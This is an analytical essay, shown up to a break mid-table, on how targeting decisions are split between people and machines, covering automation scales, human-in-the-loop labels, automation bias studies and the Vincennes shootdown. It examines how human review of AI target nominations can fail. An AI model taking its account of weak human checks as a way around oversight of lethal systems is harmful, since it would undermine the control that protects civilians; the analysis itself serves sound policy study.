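# Dividing targeting decisions between humans and machines

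## The decisions in targeting and the ways to divide them

Targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack, with which weapon and when. Machines have long done part of the work. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, trace this history back to the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. A submarine crew had already found the ship and chosen to sink it. Newer software is used earlier in the process. It searches video and other sensor data for possible targets, ranks them and proposes ways of attacking them. Some weapons also complete the attack without further human action. Armed forces that use such software have to settle which part of each decision a person makes.

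In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that it has not published. Bloomberg News reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report in June as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the doctrine, the Pentagon expects a shift from systems "in which a human initiates actions" to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A strike contains many decisions, and a person can make one of them and only monitor the next, but both phrases seem to describe a strike as a whole.

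### One strike, decision by decision

Suppose that rockets have been landing on an army's supply depot, and that a surveillance drone is circling over the farmland they came from.

*Detection* means noticing that something stands out from the background, such as a long shape beside a barn in a drone's video. *Identification* comes next and means working out what the shape is, which may be a truck with a rocket launcher on its bed or a truck carrying irrigation pipe. Up to this point the questions are factual, and better sensors help answer them.

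*Judging whether the target is lawful* requires applying the law of armed conflict (international humanitarian law). Its principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A rocket launcher is a military objective, unlike a load of pipe. A truck that carried rockets yesterday and carries pipe this morning is harder to classify.

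If the truck is a launcher, someone has to *estimate civilian harm*. A farmhouse stands sixty metres away, and a family may be asleep in it. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. So the planner has to estimate deaths and then weigh them against the military advantage, which is not measured in the same unit.

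*Choosing the weapon and the time* can change that estimate. Using a small missile instead of a large bomb might spare the farmhouse, and so might waiting forty minutes until the truck reaches open road. The principle of precautions here requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and timing that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if the target proves unlawful or the expected harm excessive.

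*Release* commits the weapon. *Aborting* remains possible as long as the weapon can receive a command, which depends on the hardware. Scharre and Horowitz note that the Block IV version of the Tomahawk cruise missile has a link for retargeting in flight, whereas nobody can recall a "fire and forget" weapon, even one that flies for hours. *Assessment*, the last decision, covers whether the missile hit the truck, whether the truck was a launcher, and who died. An error here can persist, because analysts who wrongly record the truck as a launcher will look for more trucks like it.

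Scharre and Horowitz give an open-ended list of tasks in an engagement: acquiring, tracking, identifying, cueing, prioritising and selecting targets, aiming, timing the shot, homing, and detonation. Machines already do each of these tasks in some weapons. The list omits judgements about the lawfulness of the target and harm to bystanders, which much of the dispute over human control concerns.

The pace of these decisions varies. In deliberate targeting, planners work on objectives they know about in advance and can map, such as a bridge, and may settle most of the decisions days before release. Dynamic targeting pursues targets of opportunity, such as the truck, and leaves only minutes for the same decisions. The difference matters for any proposal to place human control early. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini object to a Dutch approach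 under which commanders exercise control at the planning stage, arguing that such control helps little with a target that turns up after planning is over.

### Software that advises and weapons that select

A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends a course of action but does not itself apply force. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls this the predominant view and finds variants of it in definitions from the US Defense Department, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch. The definition is broad enough to cover some equipment that has been in service for decades. Scharre and Horowitz, writing ten years earlier, thought that any definition that captured large numbers of existing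 weapons was almost certainly wrong, because it would miss what was new. The broad definition works better for dividing decisions, however, because it depends only on who or what selected the target.

That fact puts some similar-looking weapons in different groups. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership* says the US definition excludes "fire-and-forget" bombs, remotely flown drones, and even loitering munitions that circle until the right moment to hit a target a person has already designated. The Israeli Harpy also loiters, but it falls within the definition because it searches a wide area for enemy radars and flies into one that its operator never individually chose.

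Official definitions are still changing. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) reviews the January 2023 revision of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, the directive's first major update since 2012. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy again. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, which is a critical gap behind the push to put AI into weapons.

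The line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons blurs when a human approves every strike on the machine's evidence alone. Suppose the drone's software nominates the truck (a nomination is a proposal, by a machine or an analyst, to treat a person or object as a target). The duty officer sees a box around the vehicle, the label "launcher" and a confidence of 91 per cent, and presses a key to approve. The software applies no force, so it is a decision-support system. Yet if two trucks produce the same readout, and one carries rockets and the other pipe, the officer cannot tell them apart. Given the readout, the officer's decision is statistically independent of what is actually in the field. The officer could approve fewer strikes by requiring 95 per cent confidence, but an autonomous weapon with that threshold built in would hit the same trucks.

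Approval begins to act as a check on the software when the human has information, or applies a standard, that the software lacks. Raw video helps if the officer can read it better than the software did. Independent verification helps more. The officer checks a nomination against evidence that the machine neither supplied nor used, for instance by radioing a patrol that can see the barn.

Air combat is a harder case. Scharre and Horowitz explain that a pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range cannot see the target or even a picture of it, and relies on data from a computer, typically based on radar. They still count the decision as human, because the pilot weighs those data together with altitude, airspeed, the signals that separate friend from foe, and an understanding of the overall situation. That seems right, but how much the pilot contributes depends on how often that understanding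 would lead the pilot to refuse to fire. Automation bias (the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants) can make refusals rarer than they should be.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate about military AI relies on three labels, as defined by Scharre and Horowitz. A human is "in the loop" if the machine performs a function and then waits for human input. A human is "on the loop" if the machine can perform the whole function by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. A human is "out of the loop" if nobody can intervene. When the function is selecting and attacking specific targets, humans are in the loop for guided missiles and out of the loop for the Harpy loitering munition. They are on the loop for defences against incoming rockets and missiles, which at least 30 countries had or were developing by 2015.

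The labels are useful shorthand, but they leave out most of what one would want to know. "In the loop" covers both the submarine crew who found a ship for themselves and the officer who pressed a key at 91 per cent. "On the loop" doesn't specify how long the human has to intervene. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, give about 15 seconds for the automatic mode of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. Scharre and Horowitz concede that people supervising such defences may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement and able only to stop later ones. They also point out that "out of the loop" describes a toaster, and it describes a landmine too.

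The label for a piece of equipment can change with its operating mode. The Patriot also has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, so its crew are in the loop or on it depending on the mode they select. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* makes the same criticism of the US definitions of autonomy, several of which can fit one weapon depending on its mode. Its example is C-RAM, which defends bases against rockets, artillery and mortar shells.

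The word "loop" is the vaguest part because it does not specify a task. When Bloomberg asked the Pentagon about the new doctrine, an official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV. The doctrine, however, anticipates AI that initiates actions. The phrase "in the loop" does not show whether these two statements conflict. They are compatible if the "critical" decision is release and the AI only searches and nominates, but not if the AI's actions include release.

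### Ten levels, four stages, five levels

Engineers had a finer scale long before this debate. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles for search and recovery, and set out ten ways to share a decision between an operator and a computer. In the condensed form that most later authors use, they run as follows:

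1. The computer gives no help, and the human takes every decision and action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
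9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides and does everything, and ignores the human.

The condensed list leaves out details of the original table, which *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) re-examined. The table filled three pages and had separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does. Its title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". Level 10 therefore meant full automation of one step, but later writers applied it to whole systems and teams. Sheridan himself expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the levels.

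Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the numbers form a true order. Level 3 ranks low because fetching options seems a lesser job than choosing among them. But if the computer filters the options and the human has no other way to learn what they were, it is far from clear whether the human or the computer holds the power. They also observe that level 6 gives the human time to stop the computer, yet the original table, which breaks each level down into functions such as getting options, selecting, approving and starting, has no function for stopping. This omission matters for weapons because the law of armed conflict makes aborting an attack a duty in some circumstances.

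*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) dealt with part of the problem by adding a second dimension. It divided a task into four stages (information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation), each with its own level of automation. In the notional strike, detection is part of acquisition, while identification and the harm estimate are part of analysis. The choice of weapon and time is decision selection, and release is action implementation. Assessment afterwards starts again at acquisition. Lawfulness spans two stages because it depends both on what the truck is and on a judgement about what one may do to it.

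A small change in the level of automation at the analysis stage can alter what the human understands. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. One showed operators detailed capabilities and constraints with light filtering (level 2). The other summarised the same information graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the choices (level 3). In preliminary results, military personnel generally found that the detailed display required too much work and that the graphical one gave too little detail for a complete understanding of the problem.

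Noel Sharkey, chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on autonomous weapons, later adapted the engineering research into a scale for weapons. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* sets out its five levels, which run from the most human control to the least. At level 1, a human deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At level 2, a program lists targets and a human chooses among them. At level 3, the program selects a target and a human must approve it. At level 4, the program selects a target and the human has only a limited time to veto it. At level 5, the program selects and attacks with no human involvement. Sharkey calls level 1 the ideal, thinks level 2 could be acceptable if the human really does deliberate, and rejects the other three.

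His level 1 allows computers but requires more of the person than the first level of the 1978 scale. The person must know the target area at the time of the attack, take an active part in the thinking, have time for it, and have a quick way to suspend or abort the attack. Sheridan and Verplank's levels describe only who performs a decision and include no such conditions on its quality.

### Five arrangements

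There are five practical ways to share a targeting decision. The table defines them and gives their nearest equivalents on each scale.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Level in Sheridan and Verplank | Where the human's part falls in the stages of Parasuraman and colleagues | Level in Sharkey | Loop label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The machine puts forward one target or action, and nothing happens until a human approves it | 4–5 | Decision selection, which the machine has nearly finished | 3 | In |
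| Selection from options | The machine puts forward several targets or actions, and a human chooses among them or rejects them all | 2–3 | Decision selection, from a set the machine has filtered | 2 | In |
| Supervision with veto | The machine proceeds unless a human stops it in time | 6 | Action implementation | 4 | On |
| Delegation within limits | A human fixes target types, area and duration beforehand, and the machine acts inside them | 7–10 | Before acquisition begins | 5 | Out (on, if someone can also halt it) |
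| Machine check | A human forms a judgement first, and the machine then looks for errors in it | 1 for the judgement; no level for the check | Analysis or decision selection, ahead of the machine | 1 for the judgement; no level for the check | In |

The 1978 scale fits delegation within limits only loosely. Its levels 7 to 10 differ in what the computer tells the human afterwards, while delegation within limits depends on what the human fixed beforehand, which the scale does not record. A Harpy with one hour to search an empty stretch of coast would get the same number as a Harpy with a whole province to search. Amoroso and Tamburrini's slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels comes closer. At its level 5, the program attacks based on mission goals that people defined at the planning or activation stage.

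The boundary of supervision with veto is also unclear. Sharkey's level 4 gives the human a period in which to object. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a program that selects and engages targets while a supervisor can override it. If the engagement ends before the supervisor can react, that attack has in effect taken place at level 7, and the veto can only prevent later ones.

Neither scale has a level for the machine check, because on both the machine either goes first or takes no part. The order matters because a person who has already reached a view can compare it with the machine's output.

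### Several arrangements in one operation

All five arrangements can appear in the strike on the truck. The commander has the drone's software search forty square kilometres for vehicles of a certain size between five and nine in the morning. Detection is delegated within those limits, and nobody looks at the video that the software does not flag. The software labels the truck a launcher, and this step requires authorisation because an analyst must confirm the label before anything else happens.

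The commander and her legal adviser then judge for themselves whether the target is lawful and how many civilians the strike might kill. In a machine check, a program compares their conclusion with maps and a register of protected sites, and warns them of a clinic behind the barn that they had missed. Some targeting experts hope for such a tool, according to NDTV, such as an automated comparison with public sources like Google Maps that would flag anomalies for human review. Planning software offers three pairings of weapon and time, and the commander selects the pairing with the smallest missile and the latest time. She orders the release without any prompt from a machine. The missile will then strike unless its operator sends the abort command, so the flight is under supervision with veto, although a person chose the target. After the strike, software compares images from before and after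 and proposes the entry "launcher destroyed", which an analyst has to authorise.

Meanwhile, more rockets may come from the next field. The depot's air defences switch to automatic mode, and their crew have seconds to object to each interception, while the commander is still spending twenty minutes on one truck.

An army spokesman could say that this operation had a human in the loop, and a critic could say that an algorithm found the target unsupervised. Both would be right, because they would be describing different decisions. The earlier decisions also determine what the person at release can know, so looking only at release, where the human role is clearest, doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the search software looks only for vehicles, and farm workers are sleeping in the barn. No report mentions them, the harm estimate leaves them out, and the commander weighs the strike carefully without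 knowing they are there. The filter that worried Johnson and colleagues operates here at the first stage, five decisions before she gives the order.

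## Automation bias and algorithm aversion

In the strike on the truck, the machine gave no alert about the farm workers asleep in the barn. If the commander took this to mean the barn was empty, she relied on the machine for something it had never checked. People also make the opposite mistake of overruling a machine that is right.

### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

A machine's advice is either right or wrong, and a person either follows or rejects it, which gives four outcomes.

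| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Correct use | Wrong rejection, possibly from algorithm aversion |
| **The advice is wrong** | Commission error, possibly from automation bias | Correct rejection |

A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice, as when the duty officer approves the label "launcher" on a truck full of irrigation pipe. An omission error is failing to notice or act because the machine gave no alert. The table has no cell for omission errors because there was no advice to follow or reject. Prével and Lo Bue, in *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Automation*, illustrate both errors with luggage screening. A screener makes a commission error by searching a harmless bag because the software reported a weapon, and an omission error by passing a bag with a weapon in it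 because the software reported nothing. They cite experiments that found both errors among pilots in a simulated flight, and omission errors among people who read mammograms with computer assistance.

In targeting, omission errors are probably harder to discover than commission errors. Investigators can compare an approved strike with what was on the ground, but a commander may never learn what the software failed to flag.

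Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when following it would give better results. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* that a person with strong automation bias will show little aversion, but a person without the bias may either be averse or use the machine well.

### When following the machine is reasonable

Both terms name tendencies, whereas the cells of the table describe single outcomes, and a single commission error doesn't show that anyone relied on the machine too much. Suppose a lookout identifies aircraft correctly 77 per cent of the time and a machine does so 90 per cent of the time. Friendly and enemy aircraft are equally common, and the lookout's mistakes have nothing to do with the machine's. If the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. Writing *m* for the machine's accuracy and *h* for the human's,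 the probability that the machine is the one that is right is

m(1 − h) / (m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)) = 0.207 / (0.207 + 0.077) ≈ 0.73.

A lookout who knows only these figures does best by always deferring to the machine, and will then make a commission error in 27 per cent of disagreements. Overriding the machine would avoid some of those errors but cause a larger number of wrong rejections. On these assumptions, deferring is the better choice whenever *m* is greater than *h*.

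A lookout who sees a tail shape that the machine's camera missed may identify the target more reliably than the machine, even if the machine is more accurate in general.

The lookout's best decision can also change when one error is worse than the other. If shooting down a friendly crew is five times as bad as letting an enemy aircraft pass, the lookout should fire only when the probability of an enemy exceeds five in six, or 83 per cent. A machine that reports "enemy" against the lookout's own judgement raises the probability to only 73 per cent. Holding fire is then the better decision even though the machine is probably right, so it isn't algorithm aversion.

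Measuring automation bias properly requires a standard for how much people should have relied on the machine, given the evidence they had. Experimenters usually use a simpler method, giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

### Why people rely on machines too much

Accepting an automated recommendation takes less effort than checking it. Kahn and her co-authors quote Mosier and Skitka's older description of automated output as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing". According to Prével and Lo Bue, researchers long associated automation bias with multitasking, but later experiments also found it when people had only one task.

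Trust can also grow from a machine's good record. In the weeks before the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the company's president tested the driver-assistance system. He wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) discusses his message alongside the crash, in which Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In the table, ignoring those alerts counts as a wrong rejection, but it seems to have come from too much trust in the steering. Counting rejected advice is therefore an unreliable way to detect distrust.

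Diffused responsibility, the third proposed cause, has less evidence to support it. People who work with automation sometimes report feeling less in control of the task. Prével and Lo Bue think this may also affect moral decisions, such as a drone operator's choice whether to bomb. They add that most research on machines and moral dilemmas has dealt with which values to program into the machine, so the effect on the human is still largely conjecture.

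Institutions can over-rely on machines as well. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters on the evidence of a faulty accounting system that did not use AI. The 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues describes users who trusted the system's output despite substantial evidence that it was wrong. A wish to save effort seems a poor explanation, because believing the software meant believing that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

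If trust grows with accuracy, a better machine may get less scrutiny. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. But a more accurate machine can still leave fewer errors uncaught, even with a less watchful reviewer. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 nominations and 90 per cent are right. A reviewer who catches 60 of the 100 wrong ones lets 40 through. If the machine's accuracy then rises to 99 per cent, the reviewer sees only one error in every hundred nominations and grows less watchful. Catching two of the ten errors lets eight through, although the reviewer's catch rate has fallen from 60 to 20 per cent.

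Accuracy may drop again, for example if the enemy starts using decoys unlike anything in the training data. If it falls to 90 per cent and the reviewer still catches only a fifth of the errors, 80 errors get through, twice as many as before the improvement.

### An aircraft test in nine countries

Military evidence on these tendencies is thin, and much of it comes from a single online task. Horowitz and Kahn gave the task to about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from its features. They began with five untimed practice rounds, with feedback on each answer. They then completed ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, with seven or ten seconds per identification and the aircraft's features partly or wholly hidden.

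After giving a first answer, the participant usually received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing" it, but the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. The participant could then keep the first answer or switch. In a control condition, the participant received no advice and the first answer stood. No actual AI took part, so the results concern how people respond to a label and a recommendation, and don't depend on how good AI was in 2022.

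Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to overestimate both it and their own understanding, and people who know a lot to fall in between. They scored each participant's knowledge, familiarity and experience on an index from 0 to 1. With AI advice, the predicted probability of switching rose from 20 per cent at the bottom of the index to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent at the top.

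The fall in switching among the most knowledgeable people is less certain than these numbers suggest. No participant scored above 0.86, where the published coefficients imply a switching rate of about 19 per cent. The implied rate reaches 16 per cent only at a score of 1. By these estimates, the most knowledgeable participants switched about as often as the least knowledgeable.

Because the advice was random, a switch could correct a mistake or introduce one. A supplementary analysis gives better evidence because it looks at whether switches improved the answer. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of AI-prompted switches that were corrections rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased.

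Participants got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from an extensively tested adviser. Participants with no correct practice answers switched on AI advice over 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

### Cadets compared with the public

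In a 2026 article, Kahn and colleagues describe repeating the task with future officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point, and 236 completed the task for a small bonus in course points. The researchers compared them with 702 participants in the earlier survey, from all nine countries, who were at most 25 years old and had attended university.

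Cadets switched after 14 per cent of the advice they received, and the public after 23 per cent. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in training, but whether it was described as an AI or a human made no significant difference. Neither description significantly affected how often the matched public switched.

To count errors, the researchers used only the easy rounds with AI advice, in which a participant could check the aircraft against a guide.

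| Measure | Cadets | Public | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications in practice | 77% | 52% | Practice rounds |
| Commission errors | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | All easy rounds with AI advice |
| Predicted commission errors | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easy rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Right advice coded as rejected | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | All easy rounds with AI advice |

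The two rates of commission error measure the same behaviour with different denominators. The 702 members of the public had five easy rounds each, and about 45 per cent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 easy rounds with advice. The published total of 1,592 therefore seems to include all of these rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong. Commission errors are possible only when the advice is wrong, so including the rounds with right advice roughly halves the rate. The higher figures come from a regression that covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for practice score, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. Its 95 per cent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public. They don't overlap, although the cadets' figure is based on only about 20 errors.

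Even the higher figures understate how often wrong advice misled people who had first answered correctly. The task had two possible answers, so wrong advice could cause an error only when the first answer was correct. If people were as accurate in the easy rounds as they were during practice, wrong advice turned about 11 per cent of the cadets' correct first answers into errors, and 35 per cent of the public's.

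The 45 per cent figure probably doesn't show widespread algorithm aversion. The researchers coded people as following advice only if they switched to it. About half of the 1,592 public rounds, or 796, should have carried correct advice, so 718 rejections would mean that people turned down nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes rounds where the advice agreed with the person's first answer and there was nothing to switch. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more prone to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that cadets were no less averse than the public. Neither conclusion follows if agreement was counted as rejection. The researchers concede that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

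The same counts give a rough estimate of whether the advice helped. Assuming the advice was right half the time, the public switched to the right answer about 80 times and to the wrong one 143 times, so the advice made them less accurate. Cadets switched to the right answer about 30 times and to the wrong one 20 times. If the split was slightly uneven, the cadets' small gain could disappear, but the public would still have become less accurate.

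### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain why cadets made fewer commission errors, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all cadets about AI and about decision-making in war. But the experiment compares people who attended West Point with people who didn't, and the groups differ in many other ways.

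Skill is the most obvious rival explanation. The public scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing, while the cadets scored 77 per cent, and a person who can read the wing shape needs an adviser less. The regression adjusts for practice score and still finds a gap, which is some evidence that more than skill is involved. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so adjusting for them removes only part of its effect. Practice score did not significantly predict commission errors in this regression, although it did predict switching in the much larger survey.

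The evidence for AI education is weaker. Neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted commission errors in the regression. (In a non-military study of judging real and synthetic faces, however, Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports that AI tools may more easily mislead people who think well of AI.) The cadets averaged 0.41 on the background index, against 0.25 for the matched public, and the researchers infer that cadets had moved past the peak of the curve towards good calibration. The peak was near 0.2 in the raw averages from the nine countries, but the fitted model's coefficients put it at 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average. The comparison is rough because the two studies weighted the index differently, but it gives no reason to expect cadets to switch less.

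The two groups were also tested at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after generative AI had come into wide use. Kahn and colleagues reply that the task does not depend on technological knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little, but they also write that some of the cadets' higher AI scores undoubtedly reflect those three years. Young Americans with degrees but no military training, tested in 2025, would have made a better comparison group than people from nine countries tested in 2022. Testing the same cadets before and after their training would have been better still.

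The experiment also did not measure omission errors. Participants in the control condition gave only one answer, so nobody could catch what the machine had missed. The cadets may be just as likely as anyone else to make such errors, for example by overlooking the people in the barn.

Finally, the error comparison shows how often people followed wrong advice from an AI but leaves out the rounds with a human adviser. The cadets' switching rates suggest that they may have followed wrong advice from a human about as often. If so, West Point cadets are better at handling advice in general, which would be useful to an army but is not the same as resisting automation bias.

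### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference in a simulated drone campaign. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 650 milliseconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said which mark it had carried, rated their confidence, and heard a robot's opinion. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

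To encourage participants to take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Sparing everyone was not a safe choice, because in the scenario surviving enemies would harm civilians too. The robot described itself as able to process such images but fallible. It did not actually process them, and it disagreed with half of the participants' initial answers regardless of whether they were right.

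| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates | 423 Americans online |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed with them, participants almost always kept their answers. The robot's form made little difference. In the first experiment, a physically present humanoid had no more influence than a projected one. In the second, participants reversed 67.9 per cent of the answers that an expressive humanoid disputed and 65.1 per cent of those that a plain machine disputed in a text box.

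These rates are not directly comparable with the switching rates in the aircraft test, which include rounds where the adviser agreed. Random advice in a two-answer task contradicts half of all first answers, so the public's 23 per cent corresponds to about 46 per cent of disagreements, and the cadets' 14 per cent to about 28 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the drone participants deferred more. One plausible reason is that the mark had vanished and they had to rely on memory, whereas people in the easy aircraft rounds could check the shape against a guide.

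Some of this deference was reasonable. In both experiments, participants who reversed an answer had been less confident in it than those who kept theirs (about 49 against 66 on a 100-point scale in the first). Participants also could not easily have noticed that the robot was guessing. They never learned whether an answer was right, and because their first answers were 65 to 72 per cent accurate, even a perfect adviser would have disagreed with them in three or four trials out of 12, compared with six for the robot.

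The participants had no good reason to think the robot was better at the task than they were. Their only evidence was the robot's description of itself and one practice trial, in which the researchers had programmed it to agree. Yet in the second experiment they rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. This fits the definition of automation bias, since they relied on the machine more than their evidence supported. However, Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser for comparison, so a confident stranger might have had the same effect.

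The loss of accuracy is a less general result than the participants' deference to the robot. Their first answers were mostly right, so a robot that disagreed at random was mostly wrong when it disagreed. Deferring as readily to a competent robot would have improved their accuracy. The researchers also emphasize that the task does not resemble real military procedures and was not especially stressful.

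All the experiments so far asked people to commit to an answer before they heard the advice. In authorisation, people see the machine's recommendation first and may never form a separate view to defend, so they could defer more often than in the experiments.

### The airliner that the crew took for an attacker

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and acted on their own mistaken judgement.

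In the two-by-two table, this is a case of correct advice being rejected. Calling it algorithm aversion also implies that the crew discounted the information because it came from a machine. They may have been so convinced of an attack that they would have dismissed the same information from a human lookout. The West Point measure of aversion does not distinguish between these explanations either, and a single event cannot show which is right.

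Whatever their motive, the crew should have given the system's output a lot of weight. Suppose the system was right nine times out of ten, and the crew thought killing airline passengers was five times as bad as letting an attacker through. To justify firing against the system's output, they would have needed to be about 98 per cent sure of an attack from their other evidence alone. If they feared for their own ship, they might have considered the two errors equally bad, but they would still have needed to be 90 per cent sure.

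The drone participants erred in the other direction and were more willing to change "enemy" to "ally" at the robot's prompting than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist bad advice to kill more than bad advice to hold fire. But the sailors on the Vincennes, unlike the laboratory participants, thought that an aircraft was about to attack them, and they shot it down despite a correct indication that it was civilian.

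Some armed forces have procedures that favour either the human or the machine, and so accept more of one kind of error. The 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues describes the Navy's handling of Aegis as biased towards the human and the Army's handling of Patriot as biased towards the system. The Army's bias contributed to the Patriot friendly-fire deaths of 2003. Training crews only to doubt their machines might have helped the Patriot operators, but it would have given the Vincennes crew another reason to ignore the system's correct identification.

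## The machine recommends a target and a human authorises it

Under authorisation, the machine waits for a human to approve its proposal, as the duty officer did by pressing a key when the screen showed "launcher" and 91 per cent. Officials often seem to have this arrangement in mind when they promise human control. During the 2026 war with Iran, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions", according to Lyngaas's CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

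### The argument for authorisation

The argument that authorisation keeps a human in control runs roughly as follows:

1. The human can refuse any nomination.
2. The human has the evidence and the time to judge it.
3. Therefore the human controls the strike.

Premise 1 is true of the software by definition, because a machine that attacked without approval would be under a different arrangement, but it may be false of the officer. Superiors can order their staff to accept a list, or make each refusal so much trouble that few people bother. People also defer without such pressure. Even the West Point cadets, who had given their own answer first, followed some wrong advice.

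Premise 2 depends on how the software presents its work. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* combines a report by Arthur Holland Michel with observations by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which commissioned the report. Holland Michel describes software that merges several analyses, each of which used to involve people, into a single output. One person now approves or rejects that output, which amounts to deciding whether to rely on the system. That decision becomes harder as the software merges more steps. The ICRC wants users to be able to challenge an output, compare it with another source and have time to deliberate. Witnesses also warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough for control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

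The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. An officer with good evidence and plenty of time decides whether the army hits a particular truck, but has no say over which trucks the software never showed, or over the commander's decision to use a machine that is wrong one time in ten. A more modest conclusion is that the officer would probably have stopped the strike if the target had been wrong. That would still be useful, and it can be measured.

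### Counting what a reviewer catches

Suppose a machine nominates 100 targets, of which 90 are valid and 10 are wrong. A reviewer rejects a share *d* of the wrong ones and a share *r* of the valid ones. The army then carries out 10(1 − *d*) wrong strikes and loses 90*r* valid targets. The values of *d* and *r* below are invented for illustration.

| Reviewer | *d* | *r* | Wrong strikes | Valid targets lost | Wrong strikes as a share of all strikes |
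|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Careful | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.3% |
| Hurried | 0.20 | 0.02 | 8 | 1.8 | 8.3% |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 0.10 | 0.10 | 9 | 9 | 10% |

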